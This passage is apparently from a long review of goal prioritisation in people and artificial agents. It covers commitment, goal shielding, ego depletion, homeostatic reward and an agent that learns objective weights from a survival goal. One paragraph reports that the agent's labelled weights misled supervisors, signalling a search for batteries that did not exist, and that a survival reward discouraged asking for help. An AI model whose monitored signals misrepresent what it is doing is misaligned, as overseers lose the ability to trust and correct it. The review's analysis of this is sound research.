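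Louro and colleagues attribute this reversal to changes in expectancy. A person who has lost two kilograms and wants to lose 20 may doubt they will succeed. A good week makes success seem possible, so they try harder, whereas a bad week may convince them to give up. For a person with one kilogram to go, success already seems likely. After a good week they may think they can relax, but after a bad week they may see that they need to keep trying. This fits the board-clicking experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues, in which effort was also greatest at moderate expectancy.

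The finding means that a rule based on speed of progress alone is incomplete. An agent that raises a goal's priority whenever progress is slower than expected will put more and more effort into a distant goal it has little chance of reaching, whereas a person would begin to get discouraged. The agent also needs an estimate of its chance of success, as it did in the formula for effort under a deadline.

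Many studies have found a goal gradient, a tendency to work harder as the goal gets closer, which is some evidence against coasting but doesn't rule it out. Becker and van der Pligt (2015), in *Forcing your luck*, found the gradient even in games of chance, where effort can't affect the result. In three studies, which included players in a television game show, people put in more effort as the end of the game approached. The participants described these changes as unintentional and didn't think they helped. Coasting is compatible with a goal gradient because people could generally work harder near a goal and still ease off when they get there faster than expected. Louro and colleagues present their findings as amending the goal gradient, not rejecting it.

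The momentum model of Aenugu and O'Doherty is harder to reconcile with coasting. It defines a goal's momentum as

momentum = progress so far × current rate of reward

In the token-collecting task, a person who has six tokens and has recently been getting one every two turns has a momentum of 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the rate rises to 0.8 tokens per turn, momentum rises to 4.8, and the person becomes more likely to stay with that goal. Under Carver's theory, by contrast, an unexpected acceleration should make the goal easier to leave.

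A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Aenugu and O'Doherty's participants earned nothing until they completed a set, and they had no schedule to get ahead of. The translator can slow down because she has a deadline and knows how much she needs to do each day. Without a deadline, faster progress is a good reason to continue, because the goal will take less time to finish. Coasting therefore seems more useful when each goal has a level of progress that is good enough than when more progress is always better.

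### Moors's goal-directed theory

The psychologist Agnes Moors has proposed a goal-directed theory in which emotion needs no mechanism of its own. As *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* summarises it, behaviour comes from cycles with two main stages. First, a person compares a current, anticipated or imagined state with a desired one and detects a discrepancy. Then they select the option with the highest expected utility for reducing it. Several cycles can run at once and compete for control of behaviour.

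These cycles produce both ordinary and emotional behaviour. The episodes people call emotional tend to involve a goal of particularly high value. Someone who leaves a shop because it has no bread and someone who flees because it is on fire both act to reduce a discrepancy, but the second person's life is at stake. Moors describes a continuum between the two cases rather than a sharp boundary.

In Simon's account, an engineer should therefore add an interrupt to the system that pursues goals. In Moors's, the engineer should instead make sure that the system compares goals correctly and values the important ones highly enough, and emotional behaviour will follow. This leaves open how the value of each goal should change from one situation to the next.

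### Learning which objective matters now

*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, which Shiqi Liu and three colleagues published in August 2026, describes an artificial agent with one high-level goal, survival. From that goal, the agent learns how much weight to give lower-level objectives, such as collecting food and saving energy, in each situation.

The researchers built the agent in two stages. The first produces an inner controller that can act under any set of weights. For each state s and action a, and for a given set of weights w, the controller estimates a vector Q(s, a, w). This vector contains the total future reward it expects on each objective. The controller then picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

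action = the a that maximizes w · Q(s, a, w)

Suppose that going for a battery is expected to yield 2 points of achievement and 8 of energy, while going for fruit is expected to yield 10 of achievement and −3 of energy. With weights of 0.9 for achievement and 0.1 for energy, the battery scores 2.6 and the fruit 8.7, so the agent goes for the fruit. With the weights reversed, the battery scores 7.4 and the fruit −1.7, so it goes for the battery. With these estimates, the agent prefers the fruit only when the weight on achievement is above about 0.58.

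After training the inner controller on many different weights, the researchers froze it, so that it could not learn anything further. In the second stage they trained an outer network, e, which takes the current state and produces the weights:

w = e(s)

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The outer network receives a reward of 1 for each step the agent survives and 0 when the game ends, and it learns to maximize

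the expected sum of γᵗ × reward at step t

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A second network, the critic, helps with this. It learns to estimate how much future survival will follow from setting particular weights in a particular state. The outer network then adjusts its weights in whatever direction the critic expects to prolong survival. It gets no reward for food or energy as such, and no rule that links low energy to a search for batteries.

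### The grid experiments

The researchers tested the agent in a 3 × 3 grid that contains a fruit tree with one to four fruits and a box with one to three batteries. The agent can move in four directions, collect something or ask for help. It starts with six units of energy and uses one for every action. Collecting a fruit gives 5 points of achievement. Collecting a battery refills the agent's energy, minus the unit used to collect it, and gives an energy reward of twice the increase. If energy runs out, the agent loses 10 points of achievement and the game ends. Asking for help also ends the game.

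They compared the learned weights with 11 sets of fixed weights and with two hand-written rules. One rule gave energy a weight of 0.9 when the agent had three units of energy or fewer, and gave achievement 0.9 otherwise. The other put all the weight on energy while any batteries remained and all of it on achievement once they were gone. The researchers also trained a separate agent only to survive, without weights or an inner controller.

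A second environment, a 4 × 4 grid with two fruit trees and one battery box, added a 3 × 3 danger zone. Stepping into the centre of the zone ended the game, and stepping into any of its other cells ended the game half of the time. The agent started with nine units of energy and had safety as a third objective. The table shows the averages for both environments.

| How the agent sets its weights | Steps survived, basic grid | Fruits, basic grid | Steps survived, danger grid | Fruits, danger grid |
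|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights | 12.88 | 1.75 | 14.24 | 0.45 |
| Rule based on energy | 11.81 | 1.47 | 13.62 | 1.78 |
| Rule based on batteries | 14.53 | 1.24 | 14.39 | 1.12 |
| Learned by the outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 | 14.81 | 0.76 |
| No weights, trained only to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 | 16.26 | 0.03 |

Sixteen steps is probably the longest average survival any agent could achieve in the basic grid. An agent gains five steps per battery if it waits until it has one unit of energy left before collecting each one. It then survives 11, 16 or 21 steps with one, two or three batteries, which averages 16 if the three cases are equally common. The best fixed weights average 3.12 steps fewer. The learned weights recover 67 percent of that difference, and the battery rule recovers 53 percent.

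Changing the weights clearly helped in this task, but a one-line rule gave most of the benefit. The energy rule did worse than the best fixed weights in both environments, even though it is probably the rule most people would think of first, since it resembles eating when hungry. Learning may help here more by avoiding plausible but bad rules than by finding complicated ones.

The learned weights followed the battery rule much of the time. In 1,000 games, the agent put nearly all the weight on achievement in 2,760 states, and no battery remained in 93 percent of those states. In one typical game, it prioritized energy for about five steps, collected a battery, switched to achievement to pursue fruit, then shifted its priority back toward energy as its supply ran low. It also used intermediate weights in a way that neither rule does.

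Some of the difference in survival comes from the option to ask for help. The agent with fixed weights and the agent with the battery rule both asked for help in almost every game. With all the weight on energy, the agent tended to collect the batteries and then immediately ask for help, because every further step would have used energy. The agent with learned weights asked in 64 percent of games, and the agent trained only to survive asked in 3 percent. A survival reward gives an agent a reason not to ask for help while it still has energy, since asking ends the game. In the danger grid, the survival-trained agent asked for help in 64 percent of games, but an agent loses nothing by asking when it has only one unit of energy left.

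Learning helped less in the danger grid. The learned weights beat the best fixed weights by 0.57 steps, compared with 2.09 in the basic grid, and closed only 28 percent of the gap to the survival-trained agent. The agent with learned weights also spent more steps in the danger zone as training went on. The researchers point out that batteries can lie inside the zone, so some risk is worth taking. But the survival-trained agent collected slightly more batteries (1.18 against 1.14) and spent fewer steps in danger (0.44 against 0.61), so the extra exposure seems to come at least partly from the inner controller's limits.

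### Why the learned weights fall short

The outer network can only choose among behaviours that the inner controller already has. If no set of weights makes the controller take the best action in some state, the outer network can't produce that action either. The researchers derive a limit on the resulting loss:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × V

V is the value of the best possible behaviour. The representation error, ε, is the gap between the best action and the closest action the controller can produce, measured in the state where that gap is largest. If the controller can produce the best action in every state, ε is 0 and no value is lost.

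Outside that case, the formula is not very informative. The inner controller always picks a single action for each set of weights, so if the best action in a state is missing from its repertoire, ε is 2. For any γ above one third, the limit is then larger than V, which is the most an agent can lose. The theory identifies the right place to look for improvements, but it can't predict how much a better inner controller would help.

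The researchers regard the fruit as a benefit of their design, because the survival-trained agent collected almost none. But nothing in the outer network's goal favored collecting fruit. Their agent collected less as training went on, and the fruit it still collected reflects habits of the inner controller that did little harm to survival. If a storeroom manager wants a robot to make deliveries as well as keep itself running, the high-level goal has to include deliveries.

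The weights can also mislead a supervisor. Each one has a label such as "energy" or "safety", and the researchers suggest that supervisors could monitor them. But in the danger grid, the outer network sometimes put all the weight on energy when no battery was left, which would make the agent seem to be looking for batteries that didn't exist. The outer network did this because it prolonged survival. Under energy-heavy weights, the inner controller normally asks for help once the batteries are gone, so it had little experience of later states, and its untrained behaviour there happened to keep the agent alive longer.

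The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose several safeguards, such as a minimum weight for safety and checks on every behaviour the inner controller can produce, but the experiments included none of them. A minimum weight would help only if the controller behaves safely under that weight.

### How closely the agent resembles human emotion

The researchers don't claim that their agent feels anything. They use "emotional preference" for any mapping from states to weights, and call it emergent if the agent learned it from a high-level goal. By this definition, the battery rule is also an emotional preference, though people wouldn't normally call it emotional. Moors's theory is the closest match, because survival is a highly valued goal that determines which lower-level objective takes priority.

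The likeness to Carver and Scheier's theory is much weaker. Measuring the speed of progress requires at least two readings, and the outer network receives only the present state. Suppose two storeroom robots each have three deliveries left and four hours to make them. One has been making a delivery every hour. The other has been taking two hours per delivery because a lift is broken, so only the first is on schedule. A person in the second robot's position would have felt the difficulty hours ago, but an agent of this kind will set the same weights for both robots if the state contains only the number of deliveries and the time.

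The network's weights do tend to stay the same for a few steps at a time, but this is because the situation stays similar. The researchers suggest adding an internal state that carries over from one step to the next and influences the weights. This state could let the agent track its speed, and perhaps coast, but they haven't tested it.

Something like Carver's comparison does occur during training. The critic predicts survival and learns from how much better or worse the outcome is than predicted. Fulford and colleagues note a similar resemblance between Carver's theory and the activity of dopamine neurons, which respond more strongly to unexpected rewards. But in this agent the comparison only shapes the networks and stops when training ends, so it doesn't change the agent's priorities during a bad day.

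### Signals that change how an agent learns

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, uses the comparison between expected and actual results while the agent is running. The agent keeps a running average of disappointments, which Tiwari calls stress:

new stress = 0.95 × old stress + 0.05 × disappointment

Disappointment is how far an outcome falls below the agent's prediction, and is zero when the outcome is better than predicted. Stress raises the learning rate, which controls how much the agent changes its behaviour after each batch of experience. At maximum stress, the rate is six times its normal value.

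Curiosity and confidence work in a similar way. Curiosity measures how badly the agent predicts what will happen next. When curiosity is low, the agent acts more randomly to find something new. Confidence is high when the agent's estimates of future reward are steady. High confidence makes the agent's updates smaller so that it doesn't lose a strategy that works.

In the main test, an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, Tiwari raised gravity from 9.8 to 30 and doubled the pole's mass without informing the agent. Over five runs, the agent with the three signals recovered in an average of 45 attempts. A standard agent never recovered, and one with a different curiosity mechanism took more than 800 attempts.

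The standard agent was at a disadvantage because its learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the time gravity changed. A version of Tiwari's agent without the stress response also failed, which suggests that faster learning made the difference. But Tiwari didn't compare the full agent with one that always learned at the higher rate. Stress also never came back down after the change. It settled at about 4, where the formula keeps the learning rate within 0.1 percent of its maximum. So in this test, stress turned fast learning on and left it on, whereas in Carver and Scheier's theory a bad feeling fades once progress is back to the expected speed.

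Tiwari's signals also don't change the agent's objectives. An agent under stress learns to balance the pole faster, but it doesn't switch to another goal or reconsider how much balancing matters. Stress doesn't fall any faster when results are better than predicted, so the agent has no counterpart to coasting. Because stress responds to any run of disappointing results, an agent in a naturally unpredictable environment could mistake bad luck for a change in the environment. Tiwari acknowledges that an overly sensitive response carries this risk.

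## Staying with a goal and giving it up

An agent that mistakes bad luck for a change in its environment may drop a goal it could still have reached. An agent that ignores setbacks may keep working on a goal that has become hopeless. A simple way to control this trade-off is to give the current goal a bonus, so that the agent changes goals only if

score of the other goal > score of the current goal + c

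Here c is the strength of commitment. When c is zero, the agent switches whenever another goal scores higher, as in the MGPM. The agent switches less often as c increases.

Under the basic rule, the writer with two reports and 30 hours changes reports nine times and leaves report B six pages short. With a moderate bonus of c = 1.5, the writer changes only once, finishing report A at hour 24 and spending the last six hours on B, which again ends up six pages short. If the writer needed 15 minutes after every change to find the right place again, avoiding eight changes would save two hours, enough for two more pages. The drawback is that the writer will ignore a better job that turns up in the meantime unless it beats the current report by more than 1.5 points.

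### Goal shielding

Psychologists have mostly studied commitment as goal shielding, the suppression of competing goals while a person pursues one. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reported six studies in which activating a goal people were committed to made their other goals come to mind less easily. Researchers often measure this effect by how quickly people respond to words. In one study using this method, reminding people of a personal goal such as studying made them slower to identify a word for a relevant temptation, such as "basketball".

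How strongly people suppressed alternatives depended on how committed they were to the goal, how anxious or depressed they were, and how tenacious they tended to be. They also suppressed an alternative more if it served the same higher purpose as the current goal, and less if it helped them reach the current goal. Someone who has decided to get fit by running should therefore suppress the idea of swimming more than the idea of buying running shoes. This is useful as long as they can run, because swimming is the alternative most likely to replace running. But if they sprain an ankle, the suppression makes it harder to think of swimming when they need to.

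Researchers don't seem to have retested goal shielding on a large scale, and attempts to replicate a related finding have failed. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated a well-known experiment in which reading words like "strive" and "attain" improved people's performance on a demanding task. They found no effect among 98 people, or among 66 others in a second attempt. Those experiments tested whether words can activate a goal, not whether an active goal suppresses competing ones, so they don't refute Shah and colleagues. But they are a reason to replicate the 2002 results before relying on them heavily.

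The meaning of suppression is also in some doubt. In *Whither Inhibition?*, Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) argue that after a century of debate psychologists still don't agree on what inhibition is. They propose treating it as an outcome that people can reach in several ways, rather than as a process. An engineer would face the same ambiguity, since an agent can ignore other goals by lowering their scores, by raising the current goal's score, or by never computing the other scores.

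### Staying after a better goal appears

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) measured commitment with a fishing game. The 30 participants saw on each turn how much octopus, crab and fish they could catch, and chose one. The catch went into a net, and each full net earned £0.25. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who changed kinds lost what was already in it. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn, and each also had a 10 percent chance of jumping up and a 10 percent chance of dropping sharply.

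Emptying the net is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a net holds 40 units and is half full of octopus, which the player catches at 5 units a turn. The player needs four more turns to fill it. If the crab catch jumps to 14 units a turn and stays there, the player can throw away all the octopus and fill the net with crab in three turns.

The researchers compared the players with a model that simulated many possible futures and picked the seafood likely to fill the net soonest. The model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people stayed with their current catch longer than the model did. They became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. People's beliefs about the game may partly explain this, because the model had exact information about how the offers changed. A player who expected a sudden glut of crab to end at once would look stubborn compared with the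 model, even though not switching was reasonable given that belief.

Differences in belief can't as easily explain how the reluctance developed. Players had two kinds of reason to switch, which the researchers call frustration (the current catch collapses) and temptation (another catch becomes plentiful). Both influenced players less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation fell more. A player who had almost filled a net with octopus still noticed when the octopus ran out, but paid much less attention when crab became plentiful.

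A separate test of 100 turns suggests that attention is involved. Before each choice, the three seafood symbols flashed for half a second in random places, and players had to click where each had been. Their accuracy did not affect the game. Players located the symbol of their current catch faster and more accurately than the other two, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had been collecting that catch. Those with a larger advantage for the current catch's symbol also persisted more in the main game. The correlation was 0.50, but with only 30 people, the plausible range is 0.17 to 0.73.

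Accuracy for the other two symbols did not get worse over time. This looks like extra attention to the current goal rather than shielding in Shah and colleagues' sense, which would mean growing suppression of competing goals. The two are hard to distinguish using only people's choices, which may be why researchers often treat them as the same thing.

In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe, tracked how full the net was, even between choices. People whose vmPFC activity tracked this more strongly persisted more and paid more attention to their current catch. The anterior cingulate cortex kept responding to the value of the alternatives throughout. The brain seems to keep registering other options even as they lose their influence on behaviour.

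To find out whether the vmPFC causes persistence, Holton and colleagues gave the game to 23 patients with damage to various parts of the brain. Damage predicted less persistence in only one region, which was in the vmPFC. The five patients with damage there filled a net in about 0.8 fewer turns, on average, than the other patients, and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. Their choices weren't more random, either. Surprisingly, these patients made better decisions than the others, but there were only five of them, and the researchers decided to compare performance only after finding this region.

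### Persistence without a penalty for leaving

Players of the fishing game lost their catch when they switched, so some of their reluctance may have been a dislike of waste, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. Aenugu and O'Doherty's token-collecting task removed this penalty by letting people leave a half-finished set and find it unchanged when they came back. People still favoured sets with more progress. They also kept returning to such sets after leaving them, which a dislike of switching alone wouldn't explain.

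The momentum model accounts for this by learning slowly. It values a goal at v × m + b, where m is the fraction completed, v is the learned speed of progress and b is a constant for that goal. After each attempt it computes

δ = γ × (value after the attempt) − (value before it)

and then adds α × δ × m to v and α × δ to b. The discount factor, γ, is a little below 1, and α is the learning rate. If an attempt fails, the value before and after is the same, so δ is small and negative. Suppose a goal is half complete, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.4. Each failure then lowers the goal's value by 5 percent, and it takes 14 failures in a row to cut the value in half. A person who learned this way would keep trying for quite a while after a goal had stopped moving.

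In another experiment, with 39 people, the sets needed four, six or eight tokens. A set with two of four tokens and a set with six of eight are both two tokens from completion, but the first is 50 percent done and the second 75 percent. The momentum model, which uses the fraction completed, explained people's choices better than a model that counted the tokens left. This makes the rule awkward to copy, because an engineer can change the fraction just by redefining where a goal begins.

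Not everyone seems to use momentum. In their first experiment, Aenugu and O'Doherty found that momentum explained the behavior of 72 percent of people better than a simpler strategy of finding the most plentiful token and sticking with it. The figure fell to 58 percent when they told people how uneven the odds were. The people who fit the simpler strategy also did better at the task. Commitment in people therefore depends partly on what they know, so a fixed value of c would model it only crudely.

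*Building agency* (Aenugu, 2027), a Caltech thesis defended in May 2026, extends the model to goals that have subgoals. In this version, progress and speed build momentum at both levels, and people tend to show what Aenugu calls depth-first persistence. A storeroom worker with this habit would finish one shelf, then the rest of that aisle, before starting another aisle. Aenugu argues that such persistence makes people more efficient and can help them build small, reusable skills. *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior* (Aenugu, 2026) reports brain scans of 29 people doing a task of this kind, which showed that separate brain systems supported the goals and the subgoals.

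The thesis also models commitment as an attractor, a state that a network of simulated neurons tends to return to after a small disturbance, much as a marble in a bowl rolls back after a nudge but leaves the bowl if pushed hard enough. Progress and speed change how strongly each goal attracts the network. Aenugu suggests that switching costs may come from the network's tendency to stay in its current state, which it must overcome to leave a goal. If so, nobody has to add a bonus like c by hand. This is still a hypothesis, which the thesis presents as groundwork.

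### Why stubbornness can pay

People who stick with a goal too long in a laboratory game earn less. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, argues that the same habit may serve people well over a lifetime, because the game leaves out most of the disadvantages of changing goals.

Part of their argument is that staying with a goal saves thinking. A person who decides in the morning what to cook that evening can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day. They can also ask a housemate to pick up an ingredient, which would be pointless if the plan might change by lunchtime. Switching takes mental effort too, but this can't be the whole explanation, because people often keep a goal even when they have to make an effort to find another way to reach it. For example, people who find that a shop has run out of an ingredient will often drive to another shop when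 they could have cooked something else.

Commitment can also keep people from abandoning a good decision when they are tempted. A student who decides on Sunday to stay in and write on Friday may find on Friday that going out looks better, as temporal motivation theory predicts. If the student doesn't reconsider the decision, they won't reverse it. Philosophers call this rational non-reconsideration. It helps only if the earlier decision was the better one. People who make a poor decision because they are tired or badly informed will stick to it just as firmly.

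The last reason the review gives is that goals create motivation where the underlying value is too remote to guide action. Its example comes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but during a match they want to win, and that desire guides their actions from one second to the next in a way that "be healthy" can't. But they may also keep trying to win after the game has stopped being healthy or friendly.

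Some evidence suggests that choosing a goal is enough to create an attachment to it. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, adults and children chose between two goals and learned only afterwards what each would take to reach. They tended to stay with their choice even when the other goal would take less. They had invested nothing yet, so sunk costs can't explain this.

These are reasons why stubbornness could be useful, but the review doesn't show that people are stubborn to the right degree. It does predict that commitment should be stronger where there are many alternatives to consider, where information is hard to get, and where people expect to be tempted. If researchers found that people were equally stubborn regardless of these conditions, stubbornness would look much more like a bias.

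### Letting a goal go

Aenugu's thesis distinguishes interrupting a goal, with the intention of returning to it, from quitting it, and observes that people interrupt long-term goals constantly but rarely abandon them. Most of the switching in the MGPM is interruption. The writer in the model runs out of time for report B without ever deciding to give it up.

The psychologists Carsten Wrosch, Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz have long studied goal disengagement, the withdrawal of effort and commitment, especially from goals that become unattainable, such as having a child after the age at which it is possible. A person who still wants such a goal keeps sensing a discrepancy that no action can reduce. In Carver and Scheier's terms, progress is stuck at zero, so the bad feeling lasts until the person disengages. Wrosch and colleagues distinguish disengagement from goal re-engagement, which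 means finding a new goal and committing to it. A retired athlete might disengage from competing without re-engaging, and so no longer sense the discrepancy but have nothing new to work toward.

According to Holton and colleagues' review, a meta-analysis found that people who detach from goals more easily report less stress, fewer negative feelings and better overall well-being. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who disengaged more had more depressive symptoms, perhaps because the symptoms lead people to abandon goals they could have reached. These are correlations, so calm people may also find it easier to let go. The findings suggest that the ability to quit helps mainly when people quit the right goals.

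People can persist with a goal without being strongly motivated. The review also describes a study in which people with more apathetic personalities continued a sequence of actions for too long, perhaps because they lacked the impetus to change. An agent could similarly persist with a goal for too long because nothing has triggered a check on it.

One rule for when to leave comes from research on animals that feed in patches, such as a bird moving between bushes. The bird can compare its current feeding rate with a stored average for the whole area, including travel time. If the average is three berries a minute, it should leave a bush once its rate there falls below three. It needs only this one comparison and doesn't have to know the rate at any other bush.

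The fishing results fit this kind of rule fairly well, because players close to a full net were more sensitive to a collapse in their own catch than to a glut elsewhere. A bird following the rule would likewise overlook a better option, staying at a bush that gives it four berries a minute even if the next one would give it 20.

### Does self-control tire?

Muraven's proposal for artificial agents relies on a different way of letting go of a goal. He and the psychologist Roy Baumeister had argued in 2000 that self-control draws on a limited resource, much as a muscle tires with use, an idea usually called ego depletion. If suppressing rival goals uses up this resource, suppression must eventually fail, and the person will turn to something else.

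In the standard experiment, people do two tasks in a row. The first demands self-control from one group and very little from the other, and the second measures everyone's self-control. If the theory is right, the group that used more self-control on the first task should do worse on the second. Many small studies reported this result, but large ones have not. In 2016 a collaboration of 23 laboratories led by Martin Hagger, with just over 2,100 participants, found an average difference between the groups close to zero.

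Those laboratories may have used a poor procedure, so Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, let each of 36 laboratories use one of two procedures and fixed the analysis in advance. Among 3,531 participants, the depleted group did 0.06 standard deviations worse than the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. If an effect of that size is real, the average person in the depleted group did worse than about 52 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

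The researchers also compared the hypothesis that there is no effect with the hypothesis that the effect is around 0.30 standard deviations. The data were four times as likely under the first. Someone who had thought the two equally plausible should now give the second a one-in-five chance. This evidence is moderate and is compatible with a very small effect, but much less so with one strong enough to force people to give up their goals.

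Experiments of this type usually last minutes, so they can't rule out that self-control weakens over a whole day. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) modelled people's moment-to-moment willingness to work for rewards and found two kinds of fatigue that changed on different timescales. One built up after effort and went away with rest, while the other increased gradually and persisted despite rest. Both made people less willing to exert effort for a reward, but the resource theory is about being unable to exert self-control, not being unwilling.

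That difference is the basis of the main rival account, which Robert Kurzban and three colleagues set out in 2013. They proposed that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing, rather than a resource running out. A student who has revised for four hours has gained most of what that session can offer, while lunch, messages and sleep have become more pressing. The student feels tired of revising because the alternatives are now worth more.

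Offering people more money should restore their self-control if fatigue is a comparison of values, but not if a resource has run out. Muraven himself allows that external rewards, or the importance of a goal, can let a person ignore fatigue for a time. The resource theory can explain this by supposing that people hold some of the resource in reserve, but the value account predicts it without an extra assumption. Werner and Berkman (2024) also give motivation a large role in when and how people use self-control, and stress that people can resolve a conflict between goals in many ways. For example, someone who keeps no biscuits in the house doesn't have to suppress the wish for one every evening.

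### Fatigue as a rule for artificial agents

Muraven proposes that an artificial agent suppress other goals while it works on one, and that this suppression weaken over time so that the agent never pursues one goal forever. The suppression should weaken even if the environment has not changed and the current goal is going well. He distinguishes this from discounting, because the agent may leave a higher-priority goal for a lower one simply after suppressing the lower one for so long. He argues that the same failure of suppression makes people stop working, playing video games or even taking heroin, at least for a while.

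A programmer can easily write a fatigue term whether or not people have anything like it, but the failed replications weaken the reason for expecting it to work. Muraven argues that this mechanism keeps human behaviour balanced, so an agent with the same mechanism should be balanced too. But if people stop playing video games because they get hungry or have to be at work, their balance supports a rule in which neglected goals become more valuable, and provides little evidence about fading suppression.

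People's suppression of competing goals doesn't always fade, either. *The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession*, a 2021 review, describes people so absorbed in a cause that they minimise and forget other goals as soon as they come up. Because family or work no longer competes for their attention, they come to prefer ways of serving the cause that harm everything else. On Muraven's account, their ability to shut out the rest of life should wear down. He regards people who pursue one goal beyond reasonable balance as having disordered self-regulation. That may be right, but it means that fatigue is not enough to prevent such cases.

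The rule, taken literally, also does less than Muraven expects. Suppose the storeroom robot's current goal has a score of 10 and another has a score of 4. At first the robot suppresses 90 percent of the second score, so that score counts as only 0.4. As suppression fades, it climbs back to 4, which is still below 10. The robot will now notice if the second goal becomes urgent, which is useful, but it won't switch goals if nothing else changes.

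The robot will switch only if its current goal also loses value. Suppose fatigue lowers a goal's score by 1 for every hour the robot works on it, and rest raises the score by 1 an hour until it is back at its starting value. The robot now switches to the second goal after seven hours, when the scores are 3 and 4. An hour later the scores have reversed, so it switches back, and it keeps alternating every hour. With a commitment bonus of 2 added to the current goal's score, the robot first switches after nine hours and then works in blocks of three hours.

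Neither version preserves the original priorities, because once the alternation starts, the robot divides its time equally between a goal that began at 10 and one that began at 4. An engineer could make fatigue build up more slowly or fade faster for important goals, and Muraven suggests that importance should be able to override fatigue. But the more importance can override fatigue, the weaker the guarantee that the agent will ever stop. If the engineer has misjudged which goal is important, the override will protect the wrong one from fatigue.

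The opportunity-cost account suggests a simpler design. The robot could track the discrepancy between each goal and its measured state, which would grow while the robot did something else, as the queues did in the college scheduling task. It would then switch from deliveries to shelves because the shelves were emptying. This requires every goal to have a measure that gets worse with neglect. A fatigue rule needs no such measure, which may be the best remaining argument for it, because a crude timer will interrupt the agent even when its measurements are wrong.

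### Separate algorithms for choosing and pursuing

All these designs use the same calculation to choose a goal and to decide whether to continue with it. Holton and colleagues' review suggests that people may use different algorithms for the two. In the Rubicon model, the extreme version of this idea, a person first deliberates about possible goals, then commits to one, and from then on thinks only about how to achieve it.

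Some evidence supports a difference between these phases. In three experiments, Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) showed people irrelevant words during a computer task and later tested their memory for them. People in a deliberating frame of mind recognised more of the words than people in a frame of mind for carrying out a plan, which suggests that they had been more open to information they didn't need. The review also describes a study in which people tended to choose goals by habit, based on what had brought rewards before, and then planned carefully how to reach the one they had chosen. This saves effort because a person has to plan in detail for only one goal.

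The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who is not the review's co-author, has developed this idea into a computational account of motivation in which the brain evaluates goals differently before and after commitment. Once someone commits to a goal, pursuing it dominates almost everything else, so choosing a goal is risky and the brain is cautious about it. This would explain why a person can put off renovating a kitchen for two years and then, once they start, work on it every weekend until it is done. If the brain valued the renovation the same way before and after commitment, it would be hard to explain both the delay and the persistence.

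An artificial agent should choose a goal more carefully the harder that goal will be to give up. If an agent reviews its goals every ten minutes, a poor choice wastes at most ten minutes, so the agent can choose quickly. An agent that commits for a week should spend much longer choosing, and should estimate how likely the goal is to stay worthwhile for that week. The review similarly calls for selection algorithms that anticipate how stable a chosen goal will be.

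Hierarchical reinforcement learning has a structure that resembles people's commitment to a goal. An agent can choose an "option", a bundle of actions with conditions for when it may start and when it ends. Making tea might consist of one option for boiling the kettle and another for pouring the water. In some versions the actions inside an option are a fixed routine, whereas people constantly replan how to reach a goal even when they refuse to reconsider the goal itself. An engineer could copy people more closely by fixing the end state and letting the agent plan how to reach it.

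An agent that can plan may lose less flexibility by being stable. *Factorized Prefrontal Geometry of Goal and Uncertainty* (2025) simulated agents in a task where both the goals and the level of uncertainty varied. Among agents that learned only from past rewards, those that adapted faster to a new goal were more easily thrown off by noisy results. Agents with a model of how the task worked were all flexible, but some were more stable than others. An agent with such a model can tell that a bad result was unlucky because the model includes how often such results occur.

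The weak point of any two-phase design is leaving the second phase, because an agent that has stopped comparing goals can't discover by comparison that it should give up its current one. During pursuit, it needs both a check on its current rate of progress, like the bird's threshold, and a monitor like Simon's interrupt. The threshold would detect that a storeroom robot's deliveries had stalled because of a broken lift, but only the monitor would detect the flood if deliveries were still going well when it began.

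## Goals with a best level

An agent whose deliveries are going well needs a reason to stop making them. A fatigue rule adds one from outside the goal, but set-point goals have one built in. A set-point goal has a best level, and going above it is as much a deviation as falling below it. For example, a person with a body temperature of 37°C gains nothing by getting warmer, and at 40°C they urgently need to cool down. Biologists call the regulation of such levels homeostasis.

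### From drive to reward

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a departure from a set point, such as a lack of water, creates a drive, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Drive reduction was the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several facts were evidence against it. People work for money, which satisfies no bodily need by itself. Animals eat and drink before they run short. Food put straight into a vein reduces an animal's need without rewarding the animal.

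Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea by combining it with reinforcement learning. An ordinary learning agent receives its reward from outside, but theirs calculates its own reward from the state of its body. It first measures drive, its total deviation from all its set points:

drive = (sum of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

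The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the deviations grow. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it produces:

reward = drive before − drive after

With n = 2 and m = 1, drive is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose an animal is 8 units short of energy and 2 units short of water. Its drive is then 64 + 4 = 68. One unit of energy lowers drive to 49 + 4 = 53, a reward of 15. One unit of water lowers it to 64 + 1 = 65, a reward of 3.

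| Energy shortage | Water shortage | Drive | Reward for one unit of energy | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 68 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
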